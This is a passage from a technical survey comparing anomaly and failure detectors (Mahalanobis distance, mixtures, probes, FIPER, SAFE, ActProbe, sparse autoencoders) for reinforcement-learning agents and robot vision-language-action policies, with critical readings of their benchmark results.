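The formula also becomes unstable when the features hardly vary in some direction, so analysts usually add a small constant λ to every variance. If a unit has a variance of 0.000001 in ordinary operation, a shift of 0.01 is ten standard deviations. With λ = 0.01, the same shift counts as 0.1 standard deviations. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), which describes a system that switches between a fast policy and slower planning, uses λ = 0.01 with 512 features. The constant prevents tiny fluctuations from causing alarms, but it can also hide small, consistent changes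 in units that are barely active in ordinary states.

The second score is the negative *log-likelihood* under a Gaussian mixture,

u(x) = −ln Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ).

For a point that only cloud k can plausibly explain, in p dimensions, this is approximately

½dₖ² + ½ ln|Σₖ| − ln πₖ + (p/2) ln 2π,

so it depends on the cloud's volume and its share of the data as well as on the Mahalanobis distance dₖ. This can reverse the ranking. Suppose two clouds in two dimensions are far apart and equally common, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction and the other with 1. The density at the centre of the tight cloud is 100 times that at the centre of the broad one. Three standard deviations out from the tight cloud's centre, the density has fallen by a factor of 90, so it is still slightly higher than in the middle of the broad cloud. The mixture therefore rates a state on the fringe of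 the tight cloud as more familiar than the most typical state of the broad one, while Mahalanobis distance does the opposite. In effect, the mixture measures how common such features are, and Mahalanobis distance measures how typical they are of their cluster.

The third score needs no clusters. It is the distance to the *k-th nearest recorded point*,

rₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖,

which is almost the same as HDBSCAN's core distance. In the earlier example with points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, a new state at 29 is 1 away from its nearest neighbour but 17 from the second nearest. A new state at 6 is 4 away from both. The state at 29 therefore looks more familiar if k is 1, and much less familiar if k is 2. A larger k stops a single odd recording from making its surroundings look ordinary. Because consecutive time steps are near-copies, the analyst should count only the closest point from each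 rollout. This score works for clusters of any shape, but it relies on straight-line distance, so it is sensitive to how the analyst scales the features.

All three scores need a threshold, preferably one set using ordinary rollouts held out from fitting. If 5% of ordinary time steps exceed the threshold, an ordinary 110-step run will average 5.5 false alarms. To limit the share of runs with a false alarm, the analyst can instead take the highest score in each held-out rollout and set the threshold so that only 1% of these maxima exceed it.

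### Robots facing unfamiliar opponents

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat simulated robots in four two-player games, then measured how unusual the robots' internal features became. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout, and in *Sumo Humans* and *Sumo Ants* a robot wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen. The agents came from earlier research, in which they had trained against old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

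Gleave and colleagues froze one agent, the *victim*, and used PPO to train a new opponent, the *adversary*, against it for 20 million time steps. The adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. Its training used the victim's actions but not the victim's weights or activations. For comparison, they ran the victim against normal opponents from the earlier research, an opponent that moved randomly, and one that did not move its joints.

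In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal opponent. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. In *Sumo Humans*, where falling loses the game, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

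To test whether the adversary won through what the victim observed, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the victim by replacing its observation of the opponent's position with a fixed value from a typical starting position. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the blindfolded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but its losses against the normal opponent rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary's body was the same physical obstacle with or without the blindfold, so the runner's wins against it are strong evidence that the runner had been reacting badly to the adversary's posture.

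They then recorded the victim's activations in two 64-unit layers, giving 128 numbers per time step, for 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a 20-component Gaussian mixture to the activations from play against one normal opponent and held out more activations from play against the same opponent for validation. They had tried mixtures with 5 to 80 components, and 20 gave the best BIC and validation likelihood in most cases. Even so, 20 components is a lot for this amount of data. Each component's covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, but there are on average only about 1,000 time steps per component to estimate them from, and many of those time steps are nearly identical.

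The winning adversaries produced the least likely activations of any opponent. On its own, this would suggest that a low likelihood warns of failure. But the random opponent's activations were only slightly more likely, and it almost never won in three of the four games:

| Opponent in *You Shall Not Pass* | Likelihood of the victim's activations | Games the victim lost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | High | 47% |
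| Random | Very low | Under 1% |
| Adversary | Lowest | 86% |

The random and motionless opponents also won under 1% of games in *Sumo*. They won as many as 30% to 50% in *Kick and Defend*, but a goalkeeper can win that game without doing anything useful if the kicker misses. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims cope well with unfamiliar observations unless someone has optimised them to cause failure.

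An alarm set to go off for the adversary would also have gone off for the random opponent, unless its threshold fell between two very similar likelihoods. It would not have gone off in the 47% of games that the runner lost to the normal opponent. Those losses don't necessarily reveal a fault, since a good blocker should win some games, but they are failures if the analyst has defined failure as losing. Unfamiliarity therefore did not predict failure by itself. But the unfamiliar region did contain serious failures, so an analyst looking for weaknesses could have used unfamiliarity to decide where to test, as long as the tests included opponents that try to win.

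*Sumo Humans* is another counterexample. In the other games with more than one normal opponent, the normal opponents left out of the fit produced activations almost as likely as those in the validation data. In *Sumo Humans*, their activations were as unlikely as those from the random opponent, although these opponents had been trained in the same way with different random seeds. A mixture fitted to play against one opponent may mostly measure whether the agent is facing that opponent. Fitting it to several normal opponents would be fairer, but the same problem would remain for any new opponent.

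Gleave and colleagues also used t-SNE to map the activations of a *Kick and Defend* victim. The activations were most spread out against the adversary, less so against a random opponent, and least against a normal opponent. The likelihoods are better evidence than this map, because t-SNE distorts spread and the researchers tried eight perplexities and chose the one that gave the clearest picture.

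Finally, they retrained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal opponent. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10% but raised the normal opponent's from 48% to 57%. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had made the first adversary's posture familiar to the runner but left it vulnerable to a different attack.

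### Scores computed from the policy's own features

Gleave and colleagues used likelihoods to explain failures after they happened. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) builds an anomaly detector from the features of PPO agents that play Atari games. It records the second-to-last layer, reduces its dimensions with PCA and fits one Gaussian to the states in which the agent chose each action, so each action has its own cluster. A new state's score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest Gaussian.

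Zhang, Sun and colleagues expect Gaussian clouds because of the form of the output layer. If the clouds had different centres but the same covariance, the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities would be a linear function of the features, which is what the output layer computes. But many other distributions also give a linear function, so the output layer's form doesn't show that the clouds are Gaussian. They also allow each cloud its own covariance, which makes the function quadratic, so the argument no longer supports their model and they have to justify it by how well it fits.

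If the clusters are Gaussian, the squared distance from a state to its own cluster follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate without more data. However, a threshold set from held-out rollouts is safer, because measuring to the nearest cluster makes the distances somewhat smaller and real features may have more extreme values than a Gaussian.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested three kinds of change: random noise on the screen, small perturbations computed to make the agent choose the action it rated least likely, and screens from other Atari games. Because outliers in the recordings can inflate the covariance and hide other outliers, they also tested a robust version of the score that estimates each cloud from its most compact subset of points. When some of the recorded states were contaminated, the robust version did as well as the ordinary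 one or better. In a search for risk, however, the compact subset may leave out rare but legitimate situations, such as emergency stops, which would then be scored as unfamiliar.

The three changes differ in how relevant they are to danger. Screens from another game are an easy test, since a check on the raw pixels could probably recognise them. Perturbations that force a bad action are more relevant, although one bad action doesn't necessarily lose the game. In all three cases, the detector has to recognise the altered screens, whether or not the agent would go on to fail. It can miss them if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to features similar to those of familiar inputs, a problem known as feature collapse.

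More recent systems often measure the distance in the features of a network other than the policy. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) measures it in a learned representation of a physical system's observations, and uses it to switch between a reinforcement-learning controller and another controller. This may work well for recognising unusual conditions, but it doesn't show whether the policy itself represents them as unusual.

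### How researchers test detectors

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of change. *Sensory* changes affect only what the agent observes, such as camera noise, while *semantic* changes affect how the environment behaves, such as different gravity. In the paper's tests, a change starts at a random point in the episode and lasts until the end. The detector scores every time step, and a good one gives higher scores after the change than before it.

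The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen altered time step scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since the AUROC doesn't involve a threshold, Nasvytis and colleagues also measured how many steps an alarm took to go off with the threshold set to give false alarms in about 1% of ordinary episodes.

They argued that earlier tests relied too much on noise that was independent from one step to the next. A smudge on a lens, for example, causes similar errors in every image. In their main tests, the agent trained with independent noise, and the change made each noise value depend on earlier ones:

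Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where φ sets the strength of the dependence and εₜ is fresh noise. In other tests the dependence skipped a step.

The paper compares two detectors, neither of which uses the policy's features. *PEDM*, an earlier method, trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. The paper's own method, *DEXTER*, calculates hundreds of statistics for each observed variable over the last ten steps. It then uses isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat points that are easy to separate from the rest as unusual.

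With correlated noise on the observations in Cart-Pole, DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, and PEDM's between 0.51 and 0.62. This is probably because correlated noise makes successive readings more alike, so the next one is no harder to predict. To turn the scores Aₜ into an alarm, Nasvytis and colleagues added up their excess over the ordinary average Ā,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā),

and raised an alarm when the sum passed the threshold. With DEXTER's scores this took 13 to 23 steps on average, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM's.

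PEDM did better than DEXTER, however, on severe, abrupt changes to Cart-Pole, such as an outside force or a constant error in the actions. PEDM's AUROC was 0.90 or higher and it raised the alarm within one to three steps, while DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.71. A detector's result therefore depends heavily on which changes the tester includes.

### Monitoring states and transitions

Comparing scores before and after a change can also make a detector look better than it is. If its score tends to rise during any episode, it will seem to detect a change that starts partway through. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) demonstrated this with a DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, by applying the "before" and "after" labels to runs in which nothing had changed. Mahalanobis distance and four other scores still had AUROCs of about 0.64 to 0.68, and a detector based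 on how quickly similar paths diverge reached 0.81.

To avoid this, they compared each time step after a change with the same time step of an unaltered run from the same starting seed. The path-divergence detector's average AUROC over nine kinds of change then fell from 0.90 to 0.54. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the lander's observed state rather than the agent's activations, averaged 0.65. At a threshold that caught 95% of altered time steps, this distance also flagged 74% of unaltered ones.

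The results behind this average vary widely from one change to another. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.98 when the observed values shifted abruptly and became more variable, and 0.89 when an engine command got stuck. But when observations were delayed by a few steps, the best of the eight detectors reached only 0.70. Each delayed observation is an ordinary one that arrives late. If the agent has no memory, its internal features for that observation are ordinary too, so no score based on a single state's features can detect the delay.

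Distance from the known clusters may also fail to reveal the weakened engine in Mountain Car, because the car's features may stay within those clusters. But a sufficiently accurate model of the next state under the normal engine would mispredict the velocity by 0.0001 at the first full-throttle step, because the weakened engine adds 0.0009 instead of 0.001.

In a larger study, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The main comparison used four changes: sensor noise, sensor readings that drop to zero, an abrupt shift in the observed values, and stuck actuators. They set the severity levels before running any detector. Some of the results were:

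| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Unaltered steps flagged when catching 95% of altered ones | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | State | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance with actions | State and action | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 |
| DEXTER | Recent states | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| PEDM | Transition | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | Transition | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

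The delays were measured at a different threshold, at which about 5% of unaltered steps raise an alarm. Mahalanobis distance did much better in some environments than in others, with an AUROC of 0.96 for a simulated humanoid but only 0.65 for Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, only about 7% of ACTI's alarms would be correct if one time step in 100 were altered.

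ACTI, the new method, predicts the next state from the current one and the current state from the next, then compares the two predictions. It measures how far this comparison differs from its usual value at the same point in an episode and averages the difference over 20 steps. Mittag and colleagues found that the backward prediction didn't help. A version with only the forward prediction had about the same AUROC and raised the alarm two steps sooner, so they recommend it. Averaging had a larger effect, raising ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at a middle severity but lengthening the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

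These results set a standard for detectors based on a policy's hidden features, which have to do better than a small model that predicts the next state. They don't show how Mahalanobis distance would perform on those features, where the distances and clusters could be quite different.

### A detector with two statistics

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two. DEEDEE also uses recent observations and not the policy's activations. For each observed variable it takes a window of ten steps and calculates the average, together with a measure of how similar the last value is to the earlier ones,

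s · exp(−D/σ²), with D = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²,

where s and σ are settings. An isolation forest for each variable turns the two numbers into a score, and DEEDEE averages the scores over the variables. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

Aljaafari and colleagues were unsure why this works for correlated noise, since neither statistic measures correlation directly. The likely explanation is that correlation makes the average vary more. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the average of ten errors with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.32. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, the individual errors are no larger but cancel much less, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.92, about three times as large.

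In 12 tests with correlated noise on the observations, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in six and the same in one. With correlated noise in the environment's state, its AUROC was higher in ten of 12. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE also outperformed PEDM in all 12 observation tests, but in their results for the strongest noise on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. PEDM was also far better on four of the five severe changes to the arm's actions or physics, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE. DEEDEE's two simple statistics can match a much more elaborate detector on some changes, but they are a poor replacement for a model of the environment when its behaviour changes sharply.

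### Detecting a change without predicting failure

All of these benchmarks score a detector on whether it recognises the change, but in many of the tests the change could not have made the agent fail. For three of the four changes in their larger comparison, Mittag and colleagues altered the recorded observations after the agent had completed an ordinary run, so the agent never acted on the altered values. Only the fourth change, stuck actuators, affected what happened during the run. Altering recordings is a reasonable way to test whether a detector notices faulty sensors, but even a perfect AUROC would not show whether the agent could have coped with them.

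*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* defines familiar states in two ways. The first counts every state that the fast policy visits. The second counts a state only if the reward there is at least as high as the reward a stronger, planning-based agent receives at the same time step. This excludes states that the fast policy visits often but handles badly, which corrects one weakness of a pure distance score. But the reward at a single step can be misleading, since a car that is about to crash may be making good progress. For a safety warning, it would be better to label each state by whether the rollout later failed, and then test on new rollouts under changed conditions whether adding distance to the cluster failure rates improves the prediction of failure.

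## Predicting failure in large robot and language-model policies

Most of the agents discussed so far are small networks that learned a single task. Many newer robots run a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction, such as "pick up the lid and place it on the pot", and outputs movements. Developers start from a network pretrained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The resulting model can attempt tasks it never trained on, but it often fails. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) reports that VLAs have success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. Nobody can collect examples of failure for every task in advance, so a warning sign is far more useful if it carries over from one task to another.

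### What changes with a large pretrained policy

A VLA divides its input and output into *tokens*, such as a patch of an image, a word of the instruction or part of an action. Each layer computes a separate list of numbers for every token. In OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. One moment therefore produces many points in feature space, which the analyst has to combine or choose between. Averaging is simple but hides local changes. If the features of one image patch out of 200 shift by 10 units, the average shifts by only 0.05. Gu and colleagues tried the first token, the last token and the average, and kept whichever worked best on validation runs.

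Most VLAs also plan an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first few, then the model plans again. Analysts get new features only once per plan, but they can compare each plan with the one before it.

How the policy was trained may matter more. The robot policies in these studies learned by imitating demonstrations, except for one that was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. An imitation policy has no value estimate that ties its last layer to future success. Its demonstrations also contain few failures, so a failing robot is often in an unfamiliar state. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has failed many times during training, so the states in which it fails may be familiar to it. Results on vision-language-action models (VLAs) therefore may not carry over to such agents.

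Most of the detectors are *probes*, not clusters. A probe is a small model that learns to predict the outcome from the internal features of runs whose outcomes are known. The simplest computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of features, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because it learns from outcomes, a probe can use a low-variance direction that clustering might overlook, but it needs recorded failures and may miss kinds that weren't among them.

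### Whether failures from different tasks gather in one region

Gu and colleagues recorded features from the last layer of several vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO-10, ten long simulated tabletop tasks, and mapped them with t-SNE. For π₀-FAST, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same part of the map, which Gu and colleagues call a "failure zone". In one run, the features entered this zone only after the robot dropped a pot. Features from a related model, π₀, formed a similar zone.

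The pattern did not hold for OpenVLA, whose failures formed small, scattered groups, or on a real robot arm, where the map did not clearly separate failed runs from successful ones. The researchers attribute the differences to how the robots failed. π₀-FAST usually failed by making unstable movements that took the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view, while OpenVLA froze or shook in various positions. The shared zone may therefore partly reflect similar camera views with no arm in them, rather than a general sign that the task is going badly. The usual cautions about t-SNE also apply.

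Their detector, SAFE, is a probe trained on successful and failed runs. In one version, a small network g scores the features eₜ at each step separately, and the failure score adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Each step adds between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = Σᵢ [yᵢ Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − yᵢ) Σₜ sₜ],

where yᵢ is 1 if rollout i failed and 0 if it succeeded. This pushes every step of a failed run towards 1 and every step of a successful run towards 0, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. However, the first step of a 100-step run contributes to all 100 scores and the last step to only one. The loss therefore gives most weight to the beginning of a failed run, when nothing may have gone wrong yet. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object that labelling every step with the final outcome obscures the moments that signal failure. Their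 method contrasts steps within a run, as well as different runs, to locate those moments. SAFE's second version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory, to read the features in order.

To test whether SAFE works on new tasks, Gu and colleagues trained it on some tasks and held out others. They also ran π₀ on SimplerEnv, a simulator that reproduces real robot set-ups, using another group's copy of the model. The AUROCs on unseen tasks were:

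| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π₀-FAST, LIBERO | π₀, LIBERO | π₀, SimplerEnv | π₀-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to k-means clusters after PCA | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, separate steps | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

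The clusters did worst, averaging 0.58 across the four simulated tests, compared with 0.74 for nearest neighbours in the same layer and 0.78 for the better version of SAFE. The features clearly contained information about failure that the clusters lost. The nearest-neighbour score also uses labels, subtracting the distance to recorded failures from the distance to recorded successes, so labels alone don't explain the gap.

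SAFE's advantage over nearest neighbours is less certain because the averages come from only three random splits of the tasks, and some results varied greatly between them. On π₀ in LIBERO, SAFE's standard deviation was 0.12, far larger than the differences between the leading methods.

Gu and colleagues controlled for run length by comparing all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run. Without this control, a detector that only counted steps would separate successful runs from failed ones perfectly, because LIBERO stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit.

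Differences in failure rate between tasks can also raise an AUROC. Suppose a test pools two equally common tasks, and the robot fails 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. A score that depends only on the task has an AUROC of 0.80, although it doesn't separate successful runs from failed ones within either task. This could account for some of SAFE's early alarms. With π₀-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step, before the robot could have made a visible mistake. Such alarms may reflect a difficult task or starting position rather than something going wrong during the run. They would still be useful for deciding where to test.

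The real-robot test largely avoids this problem, because Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. SAFE's AUROC was 0.87 on tasks it had trained on, so the features do help separate failures from successes within familiar tasks. The AUROC dropped to 0.64 on new tasks. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

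### Learning only from successful runs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* more directly tests the claim that distance means danger. Its detector, FIPER, needs no examples of failure for training. The paper tests it on imitation policies that each perform a single task, not on VLAs or agents trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks were sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The researchers caused failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the chair's starting position, though some runs still succeeded after these changes.

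FIPER combines two scores. One uses random network distillation, which needs no clusters, to measure how unfamiliar the policy's encoding of the camera images and robot state is. A network with fixed random weights turns this encoding into a list of numbers, and a second network learns from successful runs to reproduce the list. The second network tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar encodings, so its error serves as the score.

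The other score measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. FIPER samples many action chunks from the policy for the same situation and estimates their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample clear plans to go left and clear plans to go right, which have high variance but don't suggest uncertainty. FIPER adds up each score over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both totals are high.

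The table shows averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | What it measures | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCA and k-means | Distance to clusters of encodings | 0.61 |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar encodings | 0.67 |
| STAC | Disagreement between successive plans | 0.68 |
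| logpZO | Likelihood of encodings | 0.69 |
| Action entropy | Undecided plans | 0.74 |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar encodings and undecided plans | 0.78 |

The cluster method raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. On the chair task its accuracy was 0.50, and it raised the alarm at the very start of the failed runs. But it was the most accurate method on block stacking, at 0.75 against FIPER's 0.73, and it raised the alarm earlier. Distance from the clusters can therefore predict failure under changed conditions, but in these tests it usually didn't distinguish changes the policy could handle from those it couldn't.

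FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised alarms in 35% of successful runs. If only 5% of runs failed and these rates stayed the same, about one alarm in eight would be correct. With a stricter threshold, FIPER raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures. These figures may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers chose each method's window and type of threshold based on its results across the same five tasks.

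On average, FIPER's correct alarms came 30% of the way through the maximum length of a run. This figure is counted from the start of the run, so it doesn't measure lead time before a failure. For example, if the robot dropped the rope at 20%, an alarm at 30% would come after the failure.

### Watching only the actions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, argue that a detector doesn't need internal features at all. They say that these features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a probe may learn what failure looks like in one kitchen and not recognise it in another. Their detector uses two numbers calculated from the action chunks. The first is how much the policy changes its plan,

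TCE = average of ‖old action − new action‖² / D,

taken over the future steps that both plans cover, where D is the number of values in an action. If the old plan for a single joint was to move by 0.2 and then 0.2, and the new plan is 0.2 and then −0.2, TCE is (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.08. The second number is the overall size of the planned movements, the square root of the sum of their squares. Large corrections often come before a failure.

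ActProbe feeds these numbers, the elapsed time and an encoding of the task description into a small network with a memory. To train it, Huang and colleagues labelled every step of a run with the run's final outcome. They also tried a failure label that grew stronger as a failed run went on, but neither method was consistently better.

ActProbe was tested on OpenVLA and π₀ in LIBERO, and on π₀.₅ and GR00T, two more VLAs, in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. The comparison methods included nearest neighbours, logpZO, a version of STAC and several versions of SAFE. With scores from the first quarter of each run, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.74 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.65 for the version of SAFE that scores steps separately. On familiar tasks, the averages were 0.77 and 0.76.

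Much of ActProbe's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from its language input rather than from the actions. In a separate test on five categories of task with GR00T, ActProbe averaged 0.77 with the correct task description and 0.67 without one, while SAFE averaged 0.66. ActProbe generally did worse with an unrelated description than with none. The test could understate what the actions alone can do, because it removed the description from a network that had learned to use it.

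In a test on a real robot, ActProbe did better than two other methods but worse than a fixed rule could have done. Huang and colleagues recorded 24 attempts by a humanoid robot at two new tasks, and counted a method as correct if it raised an alarm in a failed attempt or no alarm in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 attempts, SAFE in five and the version of STAC in one. Always raising an alarm is correct in every failed attempt, and never raising one is correct in every successful attempt, so one of these two rules must be correct in at least 12 of the 24.

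ActProbe also provides the only case with reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T with PPO on a simulated task with a salad-dressing bottle, rewarding it only for completing the task. ActProbe stopped runs that seemed certain to fail so new ones could start sooner. The policy reached the standard method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulation steps, though part of the saving came from starting a new run immediately after each success.

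This experiment measured training speed, not how accurately ActProbe predicted failures. The main text describes the detector as needing no further training, but according to the appendix, the researchers retrained it from scratch at every PPO step to keep up with the changing policy. An analyst who builds a detector during reinforcement learning will probably need to rebuild it for the final version of the agent.

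### Sparse features that people can name

A cluster gives each state one label, but a robot may be lowering its arm, preparing to close its gripper and approaching a bowl all at once. A *sparse autoencoder* can represent these as separate components. It is a network that rewrites a list of activations x as a longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the original:

f(x) = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = c + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ.

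Here αᵢ is the i-th number in the new list after scaling, uᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the activation space, and c is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ.

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second penalizes using many directions at once. Each direction is called a *sparse feature*. K-means is similar to a version in which exactly one feature can be active at a time. Like clustering, training uses no information about success or failure.

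*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three vision-language-action models (VLAs). For OpenVLA, the autoencoder expanded each token's 4,096 activations at one layer into 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. On one group of tasks, its reconstruction missed 19.5% of the variance on the training data and 22.3% on data from new starting positions, so it could have lost some information about failure.

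The features were matched to a list of concepts drawn up in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature kept its name only if, on new runs, the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active. This is a stricter test than asking a person to describe some examples. However, the feature only had to be active in 5% of the cases where the concept was true. A feature named "bowl grasped" can therefore stay inactive during most grasps, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy failed to detect a grasp.

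To test whether the policy uses the features, Ahmed and colleagues forced some of them to high values while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, while forcing other features had little effect. In π₀.₅, the feature for movement along +x predicted that movement accurately, but forcing it high reduced the movement from 36% of steps to 6%. A feature or cluster that predicts a failure may likewise be a poor guide to preventing it.

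The failure detector, MIND, is also a probe, trained on labelled failures. It tracks which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. The baseline is a probe trained on the same labels using all the activations.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC with named features | AUROC with all activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
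| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π₀.₅, four LIBERO tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π₀.₅, real stove task | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π₀.₅, real cup-stacking task | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The named features predict failure almost as well as the full activations, which is encouraging because people can read them. On π₀.₅ in simulation they also halved the false alarm rate from 6% to 3%, but over 88 successful runs that is only two or three fewer false alarms. The real-robot results are too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. A variant that averages several probes reached 0.84 on the stove task, but that task had only 11 failures and eight successes.

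The high scores in simulation need some caution, since failed OpenVLA runs continue to the time limit and a longer run gives any score more chances to peak. For LingBot-VLA, Ahmed and colleagues used only the opening frames, where run length gives no information, and the AUROCs were much lower. But most failures to lift the pot happened after those frames, so no detector could have caught them from the frames used. To check that MIND did more than measure time, the researchers also tested a rule that raised an alarm when a run outlasted 95% of successful ones. Its alarms came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for MIND.

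Even so, MIND's typical alarm came after the failure had begun. Ahmed and colleagues define the start of a failure as the last time the robot drops the object or the point at which it has clearly fallen behind successful runs, whichever is earlier. A late alarm might still allow the robot to stop before doing damage.

The method is also worse at explaining failures than at detecting them. A language model used the record of named features to write short diagnoses, and it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The list of concepts left out some of the stages that distinguish one failure from another.

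### Whether internal features carry over between tasks

The studies seem to disagree about how well internal features work on new tasks. Two of them tested SAFE on the same policies in LIBERO, although they scored the runs differently. Each cell gives the AUROC on familiar tasks, then on unseen ones:

| Policy and detector | First quarter of the run, Huang and colleagues | Length of the shortest run, Gu and colleagues |
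|---|---|---|
| π₀, SAFE | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.74, 0.73 |
| π₀, single-sample STAC | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.69 |
| π₀, ActProbe | 0.80, 0.71 | Not tested |
| OpenVLA, SAFE | 0.81, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, ActProbe | 0.76, 0.74 | Not tested |

When the tasks were new, SAFE's score fell by 0.18 on π₀ and 0.13 on OpenVLA in the tests by Huang and colleagues, but hardly at all in those by Gu and colleagues. The difference could come from which part of the run each group scored, since a probe may detect a failure in a new task only once the failure is well under way. It could also come from tuning, since Gu and colleagues searched for the best settings for each policy while Huang and colleagues used SAFE's defaults. Both groups averaged over three seeds, and with ten tasks the result can depend heavily on which three are unseen.

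The first-quarter score may be flawed. If it covers a quarter of each run's actual length, a success that ends at step 200 is scored over 50 steps and a failure that ends at step 500 is scored over 125, so elapsed time helps identify the failures. ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input and SAFE's score grows with it, so it is hard to say which method benefits more.

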